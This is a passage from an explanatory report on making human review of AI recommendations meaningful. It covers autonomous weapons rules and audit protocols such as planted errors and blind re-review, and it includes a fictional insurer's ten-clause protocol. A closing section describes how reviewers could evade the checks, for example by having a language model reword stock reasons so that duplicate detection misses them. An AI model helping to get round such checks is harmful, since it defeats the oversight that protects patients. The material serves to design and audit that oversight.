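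A law can also set binding rules for the process without dictating the outcome. The person must read the file, form her own view or obtain separate evidence, and may then decide either way. Haim finds a similar idea in the informal guidance of American federal agencies, which has begun to structure how people interact with an algorithm's output instead of just requiring their presence. A process rule works well in unforeseen cases and lets the affected person point to a breach if a required step was skipped. It does less for equal treatment, because two caseworkers can take the same steps and reach different answers.

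A binding rule can require officials to use their own judgment, but it doesn't guarantee a better result for the person affected. In *Accardi* (1954), a deportation case, the US Supreme Court held that regulations required an immigration board to exercise its own judgment and that the Attorney General couldn't dictate the result. A lower court then found that the board's members had decided for themselves. The Supreme Court accepted that finding in 1955, and Accardi lost.

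### Autonomous weapons

Governments are now having much the same argument about autonomous weapons. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. No person decides on the strike itself, so it is not an AI-assisted decision. Governments disagree about when the law should require a person to make that decision.

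Humanitarian law already requires armies that use autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. States have not agreed on specific rules for these weapons.

On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, but they didn't settle whether it will be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop the text and can recommend a legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

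Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported negotiating binding rules, according to a Reuters report cited in Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so these three countries could block the proposal no matter how many others supported it.

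The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people and on those with unpredictable effects. It also wants to limit the targets, area and operating time of other autonomous weapons and require an effective way to deactivate them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. Amnesty's representative warned that without such a mandate, these weapons could become entrenched in military practice before a treaty is in place.

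The argument that some rules work only if everyone obeys them is very strong for military strikes. An army that waits for a person to approve each strike may be slower than an enemy that doesn't, so few governments will want to accept the delay alone. But for the same reason, a treaty without the United States and Russia would achieve less. Neither country has joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently withdrawn from it. Supporters may have to choose between a weak treaty that the major military powers would join and a strong one that they wouldn't.

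American policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike by an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense says designers must make sure that the people in charge of these weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The people who use the weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the design requirement ensures that people can exercise judgment without requiring them to do so in each case.

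The Pentagon's directive has never clearly defined "appropriate levels" of human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate panel's proposal would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of how it selected targets. It would also put the requirement of human judgment into law, so the Pentagon couldn't remove it by rewriting its own directive.

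The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced a new version. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April, the Pentagon envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement is compatible with the doctrine, because the quoted passage is about future systems.

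The AI supplier Anthropic has tried to set a binding limit by contract. It wanted an assurance that the military wouldn't use its AI in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court. The White House memorandum now tells agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on.

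The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Geneva drafting is due to continue through 2028.

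## How can a rule be written so that compliance can be checked?

A rule that tells someone to review each case properly does little good if nobody can check whether they did. Whether anyone can check depends largely on routine details, such as when the software displays the recommendation and how many files the reviewer gets in a day.

Data protection regulators have started to suggest such details. The longest list is the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which it wrote for the EU institutions it oversees. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) makes similar points as questions for organisations to ask themselves. It was a consultation draft, and final guidelines followed in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*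 (2025). The checklist and the draft are both advisory and rest more on reasoning and examples than on trials of the measures they recommend.

### Which decisions, and what the reviewer sees first

A protocol first has to define which decisions it covers. It could cover all decisions, only those with serious effects, or only those that go against the person concerned. The EDPS prefers strict oversight for high-risk uses and lighter oversight elsewhere. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, says that an organisation should apply its safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently tell whom a decision will affect significantly.

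A measure that covers all decisions can hide a lack of checking where it matters most. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that in automated recruitment, managers tended to weigh up the candidates whom the software scored highly and rubber-stamp the rejection of low scorers. An employer that published its average review time for all candidates could look diligent even if nobody read the rejected applications. A protocol should therefore measure the review of refusals separately.

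An organisation should also not be able to exclude a decision from the rule just because a person makes it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act.

The next choice is whether the reviewer must record her own view before she sees the recommendation. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests this for tasks that aren't urgent, because comparing her first answer with her final one helps reveal automation bias. The Dutch authority suggests doing it for only some decisions, which takes less work. In the meal-planning experiment, recording a view first gave people some protection against wrong advice. Compliance is also easy to check, since the software can save the first answer before it displays the recommendation.

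But if the queue contains only cases that the system recommends refusing, the reviewer knows the recommendation before she opens the file. The Dutch authority's remedy is to mix in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select.

### Evidence, reasons and second opinions

A protocol can direct the reviewer to reread the material the system used, or to find evidence it didn't have. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, offers a good test for police: without the algorithm's suggestion, what reliable evidence would connect this person to the offence? An insurer can ask whether the medical records would justify a refusal without the system's recommendation.

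Rereading the records is enough when the only doubt is whether they meet a coverage criterion, but it won't help if the records are wrong. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look like fraud, which a person would quickly recognise as a typing error. Sometimes the reviewer will have to contact the person concerned, though the authority warns that this can be a burden. The protocol can make the review checkable by requiring the reviewer to cite the page they relied on.

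The protocol also has to define what counts as a reason for an override. Free text suits unusual cases but is slow to audit, while menu choices are easy to count but also easy to click through without thinking. A sensible compromise is to require a category, such as "wrong data" or "fact the system didn't have", plus the fact itself, because an auditor can't check an entry that says only "clinical judgment".

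Recording overrides can also discourage them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Staff could change the result, but their handbook mentioned that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check. The Dutch authority reports that staff rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment. According to the EDPS, heavy workloads and managers who discouraged overrides also contributed. A protocol can avoid singling out overrides by asking staff to write one sentence about every decision.

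For the most serious decisions, the EDPS checklist recommends a second, independent reviewer and a written procedure for breaking ties. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision, which takes less effort, or decide without knowing it, which prevents the first opinion from influencing the second. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same errors.

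Seniority can also spoil a second opinion, so the second reviewer shouldn't report to the first. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) points out that teams make many clinical decisions, and that junior members may hesitate to share opinions or even facts with their seniors.

### Time, records and audits

The Dutch authority notes that there is no ideal review time, because it depends on the decision. An organisation can find a reasonable figure by watching reviewers work through realistic files, then set a minimum time, a maximum caseload or both. Reviewers are responsible for meeting a minimum time, and can do so by leaving a file open without reading it. An inspector can check a maximum caseload, which binds the employer, from the day's totals. Under the EDPS checklist, reviewers should have a workload quota for each shift and no other tasks at the same time.

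Performance targets can undermine a requirement for human review. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically pursued supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices. Many processed them without a proper review, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) attributes partly to targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

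The log should let an auditor reconstruct what happened. Besides the final decision, it should include the reviewer's first view, when the recommendation appeared, which documents she opened and her reason. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks organisations to record how the human was involved in the decision. But the Dutch authority warns that close monitoring can also make reviewers less willing to question the system, so they should know what the log is for.

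Technical standards may eventually settle some of this. A draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Smith reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), that neither it nor its international counterpart was final. A companion draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on overload, testing for automation bias, and keeping reviewers independent in remote biometric identification. It was open for comment until 7 October 2026. An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

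The auditor can be the department itself, another part of the organisation, an outside firm or a regulator. The first option is weak, as Ontario's hospitals showed when they reported their own checklist use. The EDPS checklist calls for regular internal audits and an independent audit. The auditor should draw the sample of files from the decision database, because an organisation that chooses the files can pick ones that show compliance.

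### Breaches and revisions

After a breach, an organisation can correct the decision, retrain or discipline the reviewer, change the process or stop using the system. The EDPS wants organisations to respond to failures by looking for the underlying cause, "not scapegoating", and wants reviewers to be able to halt the whole system without reprisal. The Dutch authority thinks reviewers shouldn't be punished for an honest mistake, though their employer must still be able to judge the quality of their work. Both positions are sensible, but they offer little to someone who was refused a loan or treatment without a check, whereas making the refusal invalid helps that person directly.

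Guidance on these points may gain legal weight in Britain. The ICO must prepare a statutory code of practice on AI. Once the code is final, courts must take it into account in relevant proceedings, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In August, the ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still a draft, and it was not the statutory code.

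A protocol can come up for revision on a fixed date, after a change to the system, or when results get worse. The EDPS checklist ties revision to system updates, because they can make the reviewers' training obsolete. It also warns that a system that people must often correct isn't fit for use, so frequent correct overrides should lead to repairs to the system.

### What 99% agreement means

How often reviewers agree with the system is the easiest figure to collect, but it proves very little on its own. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether police had good reason to trust the system or had stopped thinking about its recommendations.

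Here are three invented reviewers who each handle 1,000 recommendations and agree with 990 of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with an excellent system | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless, with a poor system | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides at random, with a poor system | 100 | 1 | 9 | 108 |

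Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she overrides. Her override rate is then

*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The log records only the total, not the three quantities that make it up, and only *c* measures how well she catches errors. By 2019 regulators were advising that reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). But even a careful reviewer will routinely agree with a system that is usually right.

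The Dutch authority treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation, which seems right. If one reviewer overrides the AI's recommendations far less often than colleagues with similar files, somebody should find out why.

### Planted errors and blind re-review

An auditor can measure *c* by planting recommendations that she knows are wrong. The Dutch authority calls this "mystery shopping". Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and immediately tells the screener whether he caught them. The EDPS recommends planting errors but gives no figures for how much it helps. Its checklist allows planted errors only if they don't harm reviewers' performance or affect real people, so a planted refusal must never reach a patient.

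Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose a reviewer catches all 60 errors that an auditor planted. If she really misses a share *m* of errors, her chance of catching all 60 is

(1 − *m*)⁶⁰.

A reviewer who misses 2% of errors has a 30% chance of catching all 60 planted ones, so a perfect score would be unremarkable. At a miss rate of 5%, the chance is 4.6%. A perfect score therefore lets the auditor say with 95% confidence only that the reviewer misses fewer than about 5% of such errors. With ten planted errors, all caught, that limit would be about 26%. Lowering it to 1% would take a perfect score on roughly 300. If the reviewer misses three of the 60, her true miss rate could be as high as 12%.

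Auditors also have to choose the right denominator for an error rate. In a 2026 trial, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and got 209 alerts, eight of which were incorrect. The force reported this as 0.0009% of faces scanned, according to Eurasia Review. But officers act on alerts, and 3.8% of those were incorrect. Similarly, if a reviewer misses 30 of 60 errors planted among 3,600 files, her error rate is less than 1% of the files but 50% of the planted errors.

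Planted errors test only for mistakes that an auditor has thought of. To find others, a second expert can decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Experts also disagree, so a third should settle the differences before anyone counts them as errors.

The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate, but the precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on the number of files re-reviewed. At 10%, an organisation that makes 50 decisions a quarter would re-review five, far too few for a useful estimate, while one that makes 18,000 would re-review 1,800, probably more than it needs. If an organisation re-reviews 400 files and finds 24 wrong decisions, the estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 8%.

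Re-reviewing a sample of decisions can't replace checking each case. The ICO's draft guidance states that spot checks aren't sufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. Spot checks also come too late for a patient who has already gone without treatment.

Time per case is a weaker measure because it can't confirm that anyone read the file, even if the review took ten minutes. It can only identify reviews that were too short for anyone to have read the file, such as one of 1.2 seconds.

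### A protocol for an invented insurer

Larkfield is a fictional American health insurer. Each working day its AI system recommends refusing 300 requests for treatment, and one doctor reviews them all. Larkfield's new protocol has ten clauses.

1. This protocol covers every request that the AI system recommends refusing, reducing or delaying. No such recommendation takes effect until a licensed doctor has decided the request. If nobody decides it by the legal deadline, Larkfield approves it.
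2. The doctor reads the request and the patient's records, and enters "approve" or "refuse" before the software displays the recommendation. Nine of her files each day are requests that Larkfield has already approved, and those approvals stand whatever she decides.
3. To refuse a request, the doctor must cite the coverage criterion that it fails and the page of the records that shows this. The AI's score or summary is not evidence. If the page is more than a week old, she must first ask the treating doctor whether it is still accurate.
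4. The doctor gives a reason for every final decision, whether or not she agrees with the system. To override it, she names an error in the data, a fact that the system lacked or a criterion that it misapplied.
5. A second doctor decides the request separately, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision, if the first doctor wants to refuse urgent care or changed her answer from "approve" to "refuse" after seeing the recommendation. If the two disagree, Larkfield approves the request.
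6. A doctor spends at least two minutes on each file and receives no more than 60 files a day. Larkfield sets no targets for speed, refusals or overrides.
7. The software records the doctor's first answer, the pages she opened, the time of each step, her final decision and reason, and the version of the AI system. Larkfield keeps these records for three years.
8. The state regulator appoints an outside auditor, whom Larkfield pays. The auditor plants one wrong recommendation per doctor per day. Each quarter, independent doctors re-review 400 randomly chosen refusals, and the auditor publishes the results.
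9. A refusal that breaks clauses 2 to 6 is invalid, and Larkfield must have another doctor decide the request within a day. Larkfield pays a fine for each file above the daily limit. A doctor who misses planted errors gets feedback and training, and one who falsifies a record faces discipline.
10. The protocol expires after one year. Larkfield must repeat the audit whenever it changes the AI system, and must stop using the system if re-review shows that more than 5% of refusals are wrong.

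### Testing it

The present staffing can't meet the rule. At two minutes each, 300 reviews take ten hours, so one doctor can't finish them in a working day. An inspector can see this from the staff list without opening a file.

Under the limit of 60 files a day, each doctor reviews 50 real recommendations, nine approved requests and one planted error, so Larkfield needs six doctors. If each spends six hours a day reviewing, she has an average of six minutes per file. Together they spend 36 hours a day, compared with eight now, before counting second opinions and re-reviews. Larkfield will object to the cost, and some of it will reach customers through higher premiums. But if a proper review takes six minutes, the old arrangement cost less because the doctor wasn't reviewing the files properly.

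In a quarter of about 60 working days, the auditor plants 60 errors per doctor, or 360 in all. If the doctors catch every one, their average miss rate is probably below 1%, but any one doctor's miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. The average could mask one weak reviewer among the six, so the auditor should report individual results to Larkfield as well as the average.

For example, a patient needs another two weeks in a rehabilitation centre, and the system recommends refusing because a note records that she walks unaided. The note was written before her operation. The doctor notices this and enters "approve", then sees the recommendation, doubts herself and changes her answer to "refuse". Because of the change, the file goes to a second doctor, who doesn't know what the system recommended and approves the request. If the first doctor had missed the date and refused from the start,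 no second doctor would have seen the file, but the software could have reminded her to call the rehabilitation centre because the note was old.

The limit of 5% in the last clause is less reliable. If the re-review finds 24 wrong refusals in 400, the estimate is 6%, but the true rate could be 4%. Larkfield might then have to stop using an acceptable system. The auditor could re-review another 400 files first, but the delay would harm patients if the system really was bad.

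Larkfield also couldn't safely use this protocol in Texas, where an automated system may not contribute even partly to a refusal.

### Gaming the measures

Doctors may soon start pasting a stock reason, such as "criterion not met, see records", into every file. Software can detect repeated wording, but doctors can easily avoid detection by having a language model reword the reason each time. The page reference is harder to fake because an auditor can check whether the page supports the reason.

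Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases, for example because the patient's name looks invented or the file lacks the usual faxes and duplicate letters. Auditors can make planted cases more convincing by building them from real closed files, changing the identifying details and never using one twice in the same office. The planted errors should resemble mistakes that appeals and re-reviews have uncovered, since an absurd recommendation is easy to catch.

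Comparing the doctors' results on the planted cases with the re-review shows whether the planted cases are a realistic test. Suppose the system recommends 18,000 refusals in a quarter, and the doctors override 720 and uphold the other 17,280. Based on the re-review, an estimated 6% of the upheld refusals, or about 1,040, were wrong. Even if every override was right, the doctors caught only 720 of roughly 1,760 real errors, or 41%. If they caught 98% of the planted errors, the planted cases were too easy or the doctors could tell which cases were planted.

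A doctor can also get a perfect score by approving everything, because every planted error is a wrong refusal. The auditor should therefore plant some correct refusals too, and re-review a sample of overrides.

Reviewers may meet a minimum review time simply by waiting. If the minimum is two minutes, a cluster of reviews that end just after two minutes with only one page opened is a good reason to look at those files. An override target would be worse, because doctors would meet it by approving whichever requests cost the least. The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as a performance indicator, which managers could easily turn into a target.

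Larkfield has more to gain from gaming the rule than its doctors do. It could relabel refusals as "requests for further information" and wait for patients to give up. The first clause covers delays for that reason, but it can be enforced only if the auditor can find them. She should start from the requests that patients' doctors submitted and look for any that didn't end in treatment, whatever Larkfield called the outcome.
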